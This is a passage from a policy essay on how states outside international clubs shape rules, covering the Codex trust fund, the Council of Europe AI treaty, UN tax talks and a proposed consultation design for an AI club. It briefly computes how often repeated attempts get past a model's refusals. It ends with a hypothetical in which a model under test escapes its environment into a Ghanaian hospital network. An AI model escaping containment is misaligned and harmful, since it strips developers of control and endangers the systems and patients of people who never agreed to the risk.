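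The fund paid for 2,359 people to attend meetings between 2004 and 2015, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*. It had much less money than planned. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* puts its income at $18 million, from 15 member states. That is about $7,600 per funded participant, including whatever the fund spent on training and administration. The fund paid for roughly 197 trips a year, or fewer than two for each of the 116 countries eligible in 2010 if shared equally, when Codex was holding about 19 meetings a year.

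Latin American governments objected to the formula. By early 2010, 23 countries, 16 of them in Latin America, had used up their years of support. At a regional meeting in Acapulco in 2008, delegations argued that the criteria discriminated against their region and complained that late travel approvals had doubled the price of air tickets. FAO's representative replied that the criteria reflected donors' wish to help the countries in greatest need. That was a defensible choice with so little money, but a country's average income doesn't show whether its finance ministry will pay for a trip to a committee on food labelling.

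### What the money achieved

In a study for a Codex committee, Slorach and colleagues tracked attendance from 2000 to 2008, before and after the fund began work in 2004. They report attendance as the share of each group's members that came to a given meeting.

| Meetings | Industrialised members | Developing members |
|---|---|---|
| General committees, 2000–2003 | 60–70% | 17% |
| General committees, 2006–2008 | 60–70% | 25–27% |
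| Separate working groups, 2008 | 30–45% | Under 10% |

Attendance by developing countries rose by about half while attendance by industrialised countries stayed level. The fund is the most likely explanation, since a general growth of interest in Codex would probably have raised attendance by both groups. However, some host governments had also begun holding sessions in developing countries, and the study did not compare countries that got grants with similar ones that did not. But the last row shows that poorer countries were as scarce in the working groups, which do much of the early drafting, as in the OECD's technical meetings on tax.

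*Public health round-up* (2015), a news column in WHO's own journal, reported that an evaluation found the fund had substantially increased participation. WHO (2025) dates the evaluation to between June 2014 and February 2015. However, *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* examined the Codex nutrition committee from 2009 to 2019 and found that middle- and high-income countries still took part more than low-income countries.

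The fund aimed to get countries to attend meetings, put forward national positions regularly and supply scientific data. Attendance was the easiest of the three. Slorach and colleagues found some progress on positions and very little on data by the end of 2009. Most of the science behind the standards, and most of the experts who assessed it, still came from rich countries. Slorach and colleagues concluded that developing countries had a large part in decision making but a much smaller one in "decision shaping".

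Written comments cost less than travel, but they also depend on preparation. The International Plant Protection Convention, which sets standards against plant pests, has held regional workshops since 2001 to help governments comment on its drafts. It surveyed participants at four of these workshops in 2009. Almost all said they had benefited, yet only 48 percent said their country had sent in comments the year before. The survey relied on participants' own accounts and had no comparison group, so it doesn't measure the workshops' effect, but it suggests that many governments with an official at a workshop were not commenting on drafts.

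Some governments told the consultants that Codex committees ignored written comments unless the sender attended the meeting. Slorach and colleagues suspected that a few of these governments were just disappointed at losing the argument, but still recommended requiring chairs to consider comments from absent members.

A few funded countries have changed what Codex worked on. In 2008, Ghana got a committee to start revising its guidelines on supplementary foods for older infants and young children. Bhutan proposed a standard for large cardamom, a spice that it exports. FAO reported that the responsible committee sent the standard forward for adoption in October 2025, after work that Bhutan chaired with Nepal and India as co-chairs. A project that the fund began in 2019 had trained Bhutanese officials and helped them to work with the other two countries. In FAO's *CAC48 / Coming soon*, an interview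 published by Codex itself, the interviewee agreed that the fund deserved some credit. Bhutan fairly clearly influenced the agenda, since it made the proposal. It is less certain how much the fund contributed, and having India as a partner must have helped.

### After the support ended

Attendance by some Latin American countries fell once they no longer qualified for grants, but the change across the region was small. FAO found that 58 percent of the region's countries attended the Commission's yearly session in 2006, 67 percent in 2008 and 58 percent in 2009. The drop from 2008 to 2009 was about three countries.

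Uruguay kept going to Codex meetings because domestic institutions had a reason to pay. Its national technology laboratory sent the country's Codex officer to two Commission sessions, and its meat institute paid for experts from the agriculture ministry. Meat exporters can see what a food standard is worth to them, but few ministries could name an industry that would pay for someone to discuss the wording of an AI code.

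Governments disagreed about whether the fund should pay for anything besides travel. Some already wanted this in 2005, according to FAO's record of that year's session, while the Latin American group argued in 2008 that the fund should stick to getting people to meetings. FAO and WHO eventually chose to build national capacity. The second fund, which began in 2016, supports projects of up to three years to strengthen the offices and committees that prepare a country's positions. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* reports that the fund has started 43 projects involving 62 countries, and that these have led to more proposals, positions and data from poorer countries. This is the organisation's view of its own programme, but the change of direction fits what the consultants found in 2010.

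### What AI adds

A delegate in AI talks has to be able to read a model evaluation, which reports a test of what an AI system can do or how well its safeguards hold. Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 95 percent of requests for help with a cyberattack. If each attempt has an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tries ten times has about a 40 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95^10). A delegate who knows this will ask how many attempts the testers allowed, and in which languages. A delegation needs one or two trained people to ask good questions, but it does not need a laboratory.

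Checking the developer's figure is harder because it requires access to the model and the computing power to rerun the test. Even Britain's institute could not count on early access, so a ministry in Lusaka has little chance of getting it. Slorach and colleagues suggested a stopgap for a similar problem in food safety, in which a country that can collect samples but has poor laboratories could work with one that has good ones. In AI, officials and universities in Zambia could write test questions in Bemba about local scams or local medicines, and an institute abroad could run them, which would give Zambia's delegates evidence that nobody else at the talks had.

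Even fairly prominent participants, such as the African Union at the G20, are short of staff, and smaller states are probably worse off. The Hiroshima Friends Group's seminars and training courses may help with general knowledge, but they don't give ministries more staff to read drafts.

Speed is the other difficulty. The Codex fund took applications once a year, with a deadline of 31 October 2009 for the following year's meetings. The G7's 2023 consultation on AI started on 30 October and lasted two months. Under the Codex timetable, a government that applied the next day would have received travel money only for meetings held after the text was complete. Bhutan took six years to get from the start of training to a finished draft, which would be slower still. An AI fund would do better to give each country a yearly allowance that it can spend at short notice, and to keep a few specialists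 on salary in each region. They could start reading a draft the day it arrives and explain it to a dozen governments. This is also a practical argument for regional secretariats, which the Financial Stability Board never set up.

### Whether the payer shapes the delegate's views

A club that pays for delegates and trains them may make them less likely to disagree with it. Delegates who want to be funded again have a reason to be agreeable, and a course on the club's code teaches them to think in the code's terms, which may make them better at applying it than at noticing what it leaves out. This is a particular concern in the Friends Group, where AI companies lead many of the projects.

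Both companies and governments have paid for people to attend Codex meetings. In 2008 the food company Nestlé paid for delegates from Mali to attend sessions of Codex, which sets standards for the infant formula Nestlé sells. In 2009 the US Department of Agriculture paid for Latin American officials to attend committee meetings on fresh produce and food hygiene. Neither case provides evidence that the money changed what anyone said, though *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* describes company representatives' places in national delegations as one way the industry seeks influence. Refusing all outside money would keep many poor countries from attending rather than make them independent.

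Pooling the money weakens the link between a donor and a delegate. Donors to the Codex fund paid into a common account, and senior FAO and WHO staff decided how many meetings each group of countries could attend. Slorach and colleagues wanted the two agencies to keep control of those decisions even if companies began to contribute. But FAO's representative acknowledged in Acapulco that donors still affected the formula.

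Recipients can also help govern the fund. The STDF is a pooled fund that helps developing countries meet food safety and plant and animal health standards. Its donors choose three representatives for the policy committee, and experts from developing countries choose another three, all for two years at a time. The chair of the fund's working group appoints the experts, so governments in the regions don't control who speaks for them.

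A regional body could also run the fund itself, as Brazil proposed for South America. In climate talks, donors already support negotiating blocs such as the Alliance of Small Island States, which settle their own positions. However, a regional fund's largest member might steer grants towards friendly neighbours, and outside donors could still stop paying. Codex's rule of giving every country in an income group the same number of trips would help prevent such favouritism. If each government also chooses its own delegates and which meetings they attend, neither a donor nor a powerful neighbour can easily use the travel budget to punish a delegate who disagrees with it.

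## What makes a club listen: the power to refuse or go elsewhere

Even a well-prepared delegate has to give the club a reason to change its text. According to one theory of international bargaining, formal rights, such as the right to speak or propose wording, matter less than a state's outside option, which is what it can do if the club ignores it. The state could refuse to apply the rules or take the subject to another body. On this theory, a club may listen to an outsider but concedes only when it needs the outsider's consent or fears a rival forum.

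The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied customers, employees and citizens can complain or leave, and that their complaints carry more weight when the other side knows they could leave. He also warned that if leaving is too easy, the people who care most leave first and nobody stays to complain.

Roughly, a threat should work when the club expects to lose more by standing firm than by conceding. Suppose a club would lose 1 unit by making a concession and 10 units if an outsider refused to cooperate. If the club thinks refusal is 20 percent likely, its expected loss from standing firm is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so it should concede, provided that this settles the matter. If it would lose only 3 units from a refusal, the expected loss is 0.6 and it should stand firm. An outsider can therefore improve its chances by making its refusal more damaging or more believable, or by asking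 for less. The African tax officials who won a clause at the OECD in 2018 asked for very little, while Estonia challenged the main purpose of the minimum tax deal in 2025 and got almost nothing.

Those officials could refuse because the OECD's working party needed their consent, so we can't tell whether they succeeded because of that formal right or because they had outside options. A better test would compare states that had the same rights in a negotiation but differed in how easily they could walk away, and the talks on the Council of Europe's AI treaty come close to this.

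### The dispute over private companies

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. In 2022 it set up a committee to negotiate the first binding international treaty on AI. Only member states had votes, but other governments could join as observers. ANSA (2024) quotes the committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, as saying that states outside Europe had helped write the treaty "in equal cooperation" with European ones. He named Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, Uruguay and the United States.

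The hardest question was whether the treaty should cover private companies. Suppose a bank in Lima uses AI to decide who gets a loan. If the treaty covers companies, Peru has to make sure the bank's system respects human rights. If it covers only public bodies, Peru has that duty for the tax office's AI but not for the bank's.

The answer changed across the drafts the Council published. In January, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applied to AI systems whether "public or private actors" were responsible for them. In July, the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped that phrase but still made no distinction between companies and governments. By December, the *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out three competing options.

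| Text | Treatment of private companies |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Covered in the same way as public bodies |
| July 2023 | Covered, with no separate rule |
| December 2023, option A | Covered, with no separate rule |
| December 2023, option B | Treaty applies to public bodies and those acting for them; states take "appropriate steps" on other companies |
| December 2023, option C | Covered in principle, but states need only deal with the risks from companies "progressively" |
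| March 2024, final | Treaty applies to public bodies and companies acting for them; states must address the risks from other companies but choose how |

Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported that the United States had been pushing since "day one" to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from Britain, Canada and Israel. The July draft's article on scope was a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so it does not show that the committee had rejected this demand.

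The talks stalled in January 2024. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* described the treaty as close to collapse when diplomats met for the final round in March.

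By then negotiators were choosing between an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless a state exempted its own, and an opt-in, under which it would cover them only if a state chose to include them. The EU wanted the opt-out, and the United States insisted that it could sign only with the opt-in. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) concluded from interviews with participants that the opt-in prevailed, reflecting significant American influence.

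The final article is slightly stricter than the word "opt-in" suggests, because a state cannot ignore companies. It may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to all companies, or it may take "other appropriate measures" to deal with the risks they create. It must declare which option it has chosen, a condition the European Commission secured. In the declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway says it will apply the full obligations to companies, while Ukraine says it will take other measures.

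### The same seat with different results

Judged by the three questions used earlier to test claims of influence in the tax talks, the United States fairly clearly had influence here. It stated its aim before the text changed, and the text then moved towards that aim. Others wanted the same thing, and one of them, Britain, had a vote that Washington lacked. But Hoxtell names the United States and the European Commission as the two participants that dominated the talks, and describes Canada, Japan and Britain as backing an American position.

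The American threat also met all three conditions for success. An AI treaty would have been worth much less without the country where most of the leading developers are based. The threat was believable because Congress had passed no general law on companies' use of AI, and the Biden administration could not commit to rules it had no power to impose at home. The EU also lost little by conceding, since its own AI Act, then close to adoption, would bind companies in its market anyway. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries wanted many signatories more than a strict text.

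The United States failed, however, to get the treaty to cover national security uses of AI. It wanted this partly so that governments with poor human rights records could not join and then exempt their surveillance systems. The January 2023 draft had excluded only national defence. The final treaty also excludes national security activities, because EU governments had not authorised the Commission to negotiate on them and the Commission refused to give way.

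This defeat suggests a limit on the power to refuse. A state can threaten to walk away over an obligation it dislikes, but the threat works badly when it wants to add one. If the United States had refused to sign because the treaty was too lenient on intelligence agencies, it would have lost the rest of the treaty and those agencies would still have been free of it. The defeat also counts against American expertise as the explanation for the result on companies. Hoxtell mentions both technical expertise and political leverage as sources of American influence, but the same delegation presumably had its experts for both arguments.

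It is much harder to show that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru or Uruguay changed anything. Hoxtell does not trace a provision to any of them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the public documents from the committee's ten plenary sessions and found no information about individual states' positions. The drafting group met in confidence, although Statewatch, a civil liberties organisation, published some governments' comments on an early draft. These five states may have improved the wording without leaving a public record, but their influence is so far unproven. By contrast, newspapers were reporting the American position a year before the treaty was complete.

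Japan and Canada are intermediate cases. They got the result they wanted on companies, but they were supporting a larger state, so it is impossible to tell how much their support contributed.

The smaller states did gain a right to join. Non-member states that took part in the drafting may sign whenever they like (European Commission, 2025), and Uruguay did so in September 2025. Other non-members, such as Chile and Ghana, have to wait until the treaty is in force and the Council of Europe invites them. The right to sign helps governments that like the treaty, but not those that wanted different wording.

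Civil society groups don't fit the outside-option theory neatly. They had no vote and no signature to withhold, and governments shut them out of the drafting group. Yet Hoxtell credits them with two gains: a requirement to assess AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and wording that expects exempted security activities to respect international law. If that is right, good arguments and publicity can change a text even when the people using them have no power to refuse.

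The published drafts make the first of these gains look smaller. The January 2023 text already had a chapter on assessing and reducing risks, so the groups may have protected or strengthened this requirement rather than introduced it. But they had taken part in earlier preparations and could have influenced that draft before publication. The participating companies had little need to argue. Hoxtell found that they had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance at plenary sessions fell considerably after July 2023.

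### What the concession bought

The treaty had 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it was still not in force in October. Five of Schneider's ten non-European states have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay).

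Hoxtell thought the United States was highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under President Trump. If that is right, the other governments weakened the text for everyone to get a signature that may never bind the United States. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, welcomed the treaty in 2024 but regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally. A club facing a similar threat should ask whether the state making it can deliver what it offers. Defenders of the concession can reply that Canada and Japan also signed, and that a treaty limited to Europe would have added little to EU law.

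Small non-members may now have a better opportunity than they had during the drafting. EU Monitor notes that within a year of the treaty taking effect, the parties must adopt rules of procedure by consensus, including rules on how they vote. The EU wants 27 votes, one for each of its member states. If Uruguay ratifies in time, it can object before the EU gets those votes, but afterwards it might have only one vote against the EU's 27.

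The Council of Europe also needs support from outside Europe to make its treaty a global standard. It has courted governments in Latin America and Africa. Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador and Ghana are among those that have expressed interest in becoming observers. These governments could ask for something in return, such as training for their regulators or a guaranteed part in the new committee that was due to take over from the drafting committee in 2026. The main text is fixed, so they would be bargaining over how the treaty works in practice.

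### Taking corporate tax to the UN

Developing countries tried to build a rival forum on corporate tax. The Global Alliance for Tax Justice's *The Long Road to a UN Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* traces the current effort to a UN conference in Addis Ababa in July 2015, where the G77, a coalition of developing countries, proposed an intergovernmental tax body at the UN. OECD countries opposed this and kept it out of the final document.

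The OECD opened its own tax talks to all interested countries the following year. The South Centre believes the campaign for a UN body caused this, and the timing partly supports that. But several developing countries had begun attending OECD meetings as observers in January 2015, six months before the conference. The OECD also needed low-tax countries to apply its rules. The rival proposal may have sped up a decision the OECD already had reasons to make.

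The G77 tried again soon after the OECD announced its 2021 deal on the minimum tax. Hearson wrote then that many lower-income countries had signed up despite complaining that they had little influence. In 2022 the African countries at the UN took the lead, and that December the General Assembly agreed without a vote to ask for a report on the options. Once the African countries proposed negotiating a treaty, the OECD's members had to take sides.

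| UN vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly, December 2023: start work on a convention | 111 | 46 | 10 |
| Drafting committee, August 2024: approve its terms of reference | 110 | 8 | 44 |
| General Assembly, December 2024: adopt those terms | 119 | 9 | 43 |

The number of opponents fell by about four-fifths in a year, mostly because European governments switched from voting against to abstaining. They had lost the first vote, the talks were going ahead, and boycotting them would have left the drafting to others. The switch is good evidence that a rival forum can change how a club's members behave, but not that they accepted the developing countries' views on tax.

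The United States, by contrast, walked out of the talks in February 2025. The remaining countries met in New York that August for two sessions that dealt mostly with procedure, and then in Nairobi in November. They are negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and one on tax disputes. They aim to finish by mid-2027.

A majority can adopt this convention over the objections of OECD members but cannot make them ratify it. Whether they ratify it matters less for some taxes than for others. Kenya can tax a Nairobi company's payment to a foreign software firm without asking the firm's government, unless a tax treaty between the two countries forbids it. A UN protocol could give countries a common way to do this even if the United States stayed out. But dividing up a multinational's worldwide profit would require the cooperation of the country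 where it is headquartered.

There is little sign so far that the UN talks have changed the OECD's rules. During the talks, the Inclusive Framework adopted the G7's exemption for American companies. If fear of the UN strongly influenced the OECD, that influence would probably have shown then.

The framework's members have since resumed discussing how to tax the digital economy, a subject that overlaps with the UN's protocol on services. Competition from the UN may be one reason, but the G7 also wanted progress, so members would probably have returned to the subject anyway. If the OECD first rejected a provision from the UN text and later adopted it in a draft, that would be stronger evidence that competition mattered.

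### Antarctica in the 1980s

The Antarctic Treaty, a much older case, fits the theory better. Twelve countries signed it in 1959. Others could join, but only the founders and countries that did substantial research in Antarctica could take part in decisions. For more than twenty years, the other parties did not even attend the regular meetings.

In September 1982 the Malaysian prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica should belong to the whole international community. A year later, the Antarctic Treaty's decision-making members let the other parties attend their meeting in Canberra as non-voting observers. They also gave full decision-making status to Brazil and to India, which had joined the treaty less than a month earlier. India's admission removed a likely leader of any campaign at the UN. The General Assembly began debating Antarctica that autumn.

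The members probably had another motive besides the threat. They had begun negotiating rules for mining in Antarctica in 1982 and wanted other countries to respect whatever they agreed. But they had gone two decades without granting access and did so just before the UN debate, so the decision looks at least partly defensive. They also gave up little, since observers could not block anything.

Malaysia remained outside the treaty until 2011 and did not share in the gains, which went to countries that had already accepted the treaty's rules or were willing to. A club under pressure may therefore divide its critics by admitting the most useful or least demanding of them.

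### The alternatives now open on AI

States that are unhappy with the AI clubs can turn to several other bodies. The UN has two new ones, which grew out of its 2024 Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. One of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum for all 193 member states, companies, scientists and civil society. The UN scheduled the forum's first meeting for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and another is to follow in New York.

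The Dialogue produces summaries of its discussions, not negotiated rules, but Oweke explains in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* how that could change. The summaries feed into consultations among governments on common priorities, which inform a review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. Governments could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, begin work on a treaty, or close the new bodies if they conclude that the bodies don't work. Oweke, who has represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, sees the Dialogue as a way to avoid repeating what happened in tax and debt, where countries were left with structures that were hard to correct.

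The second UN body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members review evidence in a personal capacity. The General Assembly asked for a balance of regions and allowed no more than two members from any one country. It appointed the members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. A scientist from Ghana on this panel writes the assessment alongside American and Chinese colleagues, whereas a government's nominee to the International AI Safety Report only comments on drafts. The regional balance may bring in evidence that other reviews miss, but the panel has no rules that a state could adopt instead of the G7's.

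China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai in July 2025, would be open to any state, whatever its political model. Guey and colleagues scored fifteen AI bodies and texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly they emphasise closing the gap between countries with and without advanced AI. WAICO's plans scored 2. Of the eight Western-led bodies and texts, six scored 0 and two scored 1.

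WAICO therefore promises what many non-members want, but in June 2026 little of the organisation was in place. Guey and colleagues also checked whether each body had a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership, and gave WAICO one point out of five. It was unclear who would fund WAICO or make its decisions. A government that joined might find that China controlled it as much as the United States controls access to American models.

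### Has any of them moved a club?

There is no clear case yet of an AI governance club listening to outsiders because they could refuse or go elsewhere. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, the forerunner of WAICO, on 18 October 2023, and twelve days later the G7's leaders told their ministers to consult economies beyond the G7. But the G7 had been working on its own AI process since May, and twelve days is very little time for seven governments to change their plans. Japan launched the Hiroshima Friends Group in May 2024, when UN activity on AI was growing, but the group gave outsiders a place to talk and no part in the decisions, so the G7 conceded very little even if fear of rivals contributed.

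The agenda of the 2026 summit in New Delhi shifted in favour of poorer countries, but India's role as host explains this more simply than competition from China or the UN does.

In at least one case, the clubs influenced a wider body. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists the G7 leaders' statement on the Hiroshima process and the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired its treaty negotiations. Peru therefore helped negotiate a treaty that drew on a G7 statement it had no part in writing.

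The clubs have faced little threat from other forums so far. The Dialogue can't adopt rules and WAICO had hardly any institutional structure, whereas the tax campaign had a General Assembly mandate and a deadline. That could change during the review of the Global Digital Compact. If a UN treaty on AI then looked likely, G7 governments would have a stronger reason to make their own code acceptable to outsiders, much as the Antarctic members opened their meeting shortly before the UN debate.

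### Why a rival forum can make things worse

Opponents argue that rival forums create separate sets of rules without making any club more responsive. A hospital in Nairobi might have to show that its diagnostic software meets a G7 code, a Chinese-backed standard and Kenyan law, each with its own tests. Large developers can afford the paperwork for all three more easily than a Kenyan start-up can.

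Supporters of the UN make the opposite argument. Oweke expects the separate AI strategies and laws of more than eighty countries to produce inconsistent results unless a central body coordinates them. Before the Geneva meeting, Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, similarly warned that if the Dialogue failed, "exclusive clubs" would continue to write the rules and fragmentation would deepen, according to iAfrica. Both sides can be right, because a universal forum would reduce fragmentation if governments used it but would add another set of texts if the largest AI powers ignored it.

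Guey and colleagues cite earlier research by Cihon and others, which found that competing forums can duplicate each other's work, but that competition also has benefits because forums can experiment and adapt. This argument for competition is more persuasive for AI than for banking or tax, because nobody yet knows which rules for advanced models work best.

Hirschman's warning is a more serious objection. If Brazil, India and South Africa put their best negotiators into the UN, the G7 will hear less criticism and may find it easier to agree without them. This has not happened on a large scale in tax, where most developing countries stayed in the Inclusive Framework while negotiating at the UN. African tax officials used the same regional organisation to prepare for both. But working in two forums takes twice as many meetings, and a ministry with one specialist may have to choose between them.

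Powerful states also find it easiest to refuse or go elsewhere. The United States left the UN tax talks, opposed the scientific panel, won an exemption through the G7 and got the Council of Europe to weaken its treaty. If clubs mainly respond to the power to refuse, they will usually respond to the countries that already have the most influence. Formal rights such as a guaranteed seat or a duty to reply are worth having partly because they do not depend on that power.

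Small states can reduce the disadvantage by refusing together. In the earlier example, a club can ignore a government whose refusal would make it lose only a quarter of a unit. But it would lose 10 units if forty such governments refused together, and even a 20 percent chance of that justifies giving up 1 unit in a concession. The threat is believable only if the governments have agreed on their demand beforehand and most of them would keep to it even if the club offered a few of them better terms, as the Antarctic members did with Brazil and India.

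## A worked arrangement for an AI club

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). People who design AI clubs have mostly written about who should be a member, and few have explained how a non-member state would get that opportunity.

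### Published proposals

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo Lucia Velasco and colleagues wrote before the February 2025 Paris summit, proposes that a core group of countries negotiate on the most advanced AI while a wider group discusses public-interest uses of AI. Countries would qualify for the core group based on criteria such as AI capabilities, pool of experts or authority over leading developers. The memo's illustrative list has 16 members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. None is in Africa or Latin America, although Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil and Chile attended the first summit at Bletchley.

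The core group would also control much of the wider track. Its members would choose the hosts and run the steering committee, which could propose guests. Hosting would rotate between regions, but only core members could bid, so on this list Africa and Latin America would have no candidate. The leading AI companies would join the core track, possibly as observers, while Kenya would not have even observer status there.

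Velasco and colleagues defend the small core partly by pointing out that countries with fewer resources already take part in other bodies that deal with AI more broadly. They also want to review the criteria periodically, which might let Brazil in later. But a country affected by advanced AI that doesn't build or regulate much of it has no obvious way to qualify. One observer from each missing region would partly fix this without making the core much larger.

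Other club designs leave out the same countries. SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, an older proposal from an American technology think tank, would build a forum on the G20 and weight states' votes by how many leading AI companies they host, with a minimum of one vote each. A member with five such companies could outvote Indonesia five to one, and Ghana, as a non-member, would have no vote. At the Évian summit in June 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body led by the United States. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) proposed adding governments and civil society to the process, but gave no role to states outside the club.

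Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues come closer in *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, which advises the G7 to let UN processes inform its positions and to add peer review to the Hiroshima process. Those changes could bring in outsiders' views indirectly, but none of the paper's eight recommendations proposes an observer or a regional seat.

More detailed designs exist for the UN. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council of 40 states to oversee the UN's scientific panel. States would serve three-year terms, with three or four seats reserved for each region. The council could change the experts' report only by a two-thirds majority, but any state on it could add a dissenting footnote. The UN chose a panel of 40 individual experts instead. The footnote would still suit a club, because it lets a state that cannot block a text record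 its objection where readers will see it.

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Camelli and de Mooij of New York University proposed a two-year process for this UN dialogue. It would begin with six months of consultations on priorities, followed by a year of thematic discussions. A first full draft would appear only in the last six months, and negotiators would revise it after regional consultations. Camelli and de Mooij also recommended online meetings open to every country's UN mission, regional workshops, written submissions that follow the structure of the planned text, and explicit targets for balanced participation.

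The Dialogue's first round showed that consultation on this scale is possible. It drew more than 1,500 written submissions in six months, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The round also produced an 18-page summary, which *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) describes as a useful guide for planning the second round.

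### A twelve-month calendar

This untested example combines parts of these proposals with lessons from finance, tax and food safety. Suppose a club of ten members decides to revise its voluntary code for developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. About 180 states are outside the club, and 90 of them choose to take part.

| Month | Step | What non-members can still change |
|---|---|---|
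| 1 | The club lists the problems it wants to address and asks for others | The subject |
| 2 | Staff sort the requests and write short papers comparing options | The range of options |
| 3–4 | Six regional meetings discuss the options | The approach |
| 5–6 | Members and regional seat-holders write a first draft | The structure and wording |
| 7–8 | Anyone can comment for 60 days, and staff enter each comment in a public log | The wording |
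| 9 | The club publishes a second draft with a reply to every comment | The wording, now with the club's reasons known |
| 10 | The regions meet online and choose the clauses they most want to change | A few clauses |
| 11 | The members decide in a plenary | Single sentences |
| 12 | The club publishes the final text, all dated drafts and its final replies | Nothing until the next revision |

Non-members have four months to influence the revision before anyone writes a draft. The duty to reply applies in month 9 as well as at the end, so a government that gets a poor answer has two months to contest it. The process takes half as long as the one Camelli and de Mooij proposed, which is reasonable because only ten governments have to agree on the result.

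### Six seats without a veto

The 90 states form six constituencies of 15: two in Africa, two in Asia and the Pacific, one in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Each constituency chooses one state to hold its seat for two years. Three of the six seats pass to new states each year, between revisions.

Under the rotation formula, a state would wait 30 years between the starts of its turns, so the seat-holder speaks for the other 14 governments as well as its own. Eight seats would reduce each constituency to about 11 states, but there would then be almost as many seat-holders as members.

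Seat-holders get drafts at the same time as members. They can speak, propose wording, join the drafting group and add a footnote of dissent to the final code. If four of the six support a request, the plenary has to discuss it even if the drafters have dropped it. Seat-holders and members both leave the room when the club discusses their own country's case.

The non-members can't block the code. Suppose each party with a veto has an independent 5 percent chance of using it. Ten members would then reach consensus about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10), and sixteen parties only 44 percent of the time (0.95^16). Real vetoes aren't independent, because governments persuade and copy one another, but the calculation shows why members would resist granting six more vetoes. A non-member might reasonably answer that a footnote is a poor substitute for a veto. The guaranteed plenary discussion is meant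 to partly make up for this, since a member would have to oppose a widely supported request in front of the others.

### What it might cost

The prices below are assumptions for one year, not quotations, and they leave out the members' own delegations.

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Regional specialists | Two per constituency, at $90,000 each | $1,080,000 |
| Central staff | Four people, at $150,000 each | $600,000 |
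| Seat-holders' travel | Six two-person delegations, four trips, $5,000 per person per trip | $240,000 |
| Venues and interpreters | Six regional meetings, at $40,000 each | $240,000 |
| Travel to regional meetings | One official from each of 90 states, at $2,500 | $225,000 |
| Translation | 400 pages into four languages, at $100 a page | $160,000 |
| Reserve | 10 percent | $254,500 |
| Total | | $2,799,500 |

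Each member would pay about $280,000. Salaries make up two-thirds of the cost before the reserve, so they affect the total more than travel does. If salaries were 50 percent higher, the total would rise to about $3.7 million, while doubling the cost of travel would raise it to only $3.3 million.

Cutting the regional specialists would be a mistake, although a club looking for savings would probably start there. Without them, the arrangement would mainly pay for attendance, as the first Codex fund did.

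The central staff are there mainly to answer comments. If the club received 1,500 comments, as the UN did, and each took half an hour to answer, four people would need about 23 working days. They could start while comments were still arriving and group similar ones, so replying to everyone is practical.

The total is almost twice what the Codex fund received in an average year, so donors might fall short here too. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave its Dialogue no new money from the regular budget, so it depended on voluntary contributions and existing staff. A club of ten could avoid this by making payment a condition of membership. The members would pay into a common fund and the constituencies would hire their own specialists, so no single donor could dismiss an adviser whose advice it disliked.

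### Following one request through the year

Suppose a company in a member country is testing a new model, and the model gets out of its test environment and into the network of a hospital in Kumasi, Ghana. The company tells its own government, but Ghana learns about the incident from a newspaper three weeks later. Ghana then asks the club to add a sentence to the code saying that when a serious incident affects a country's systems, developers should warn that country within 72 hours, whether or not it belongs to the club.

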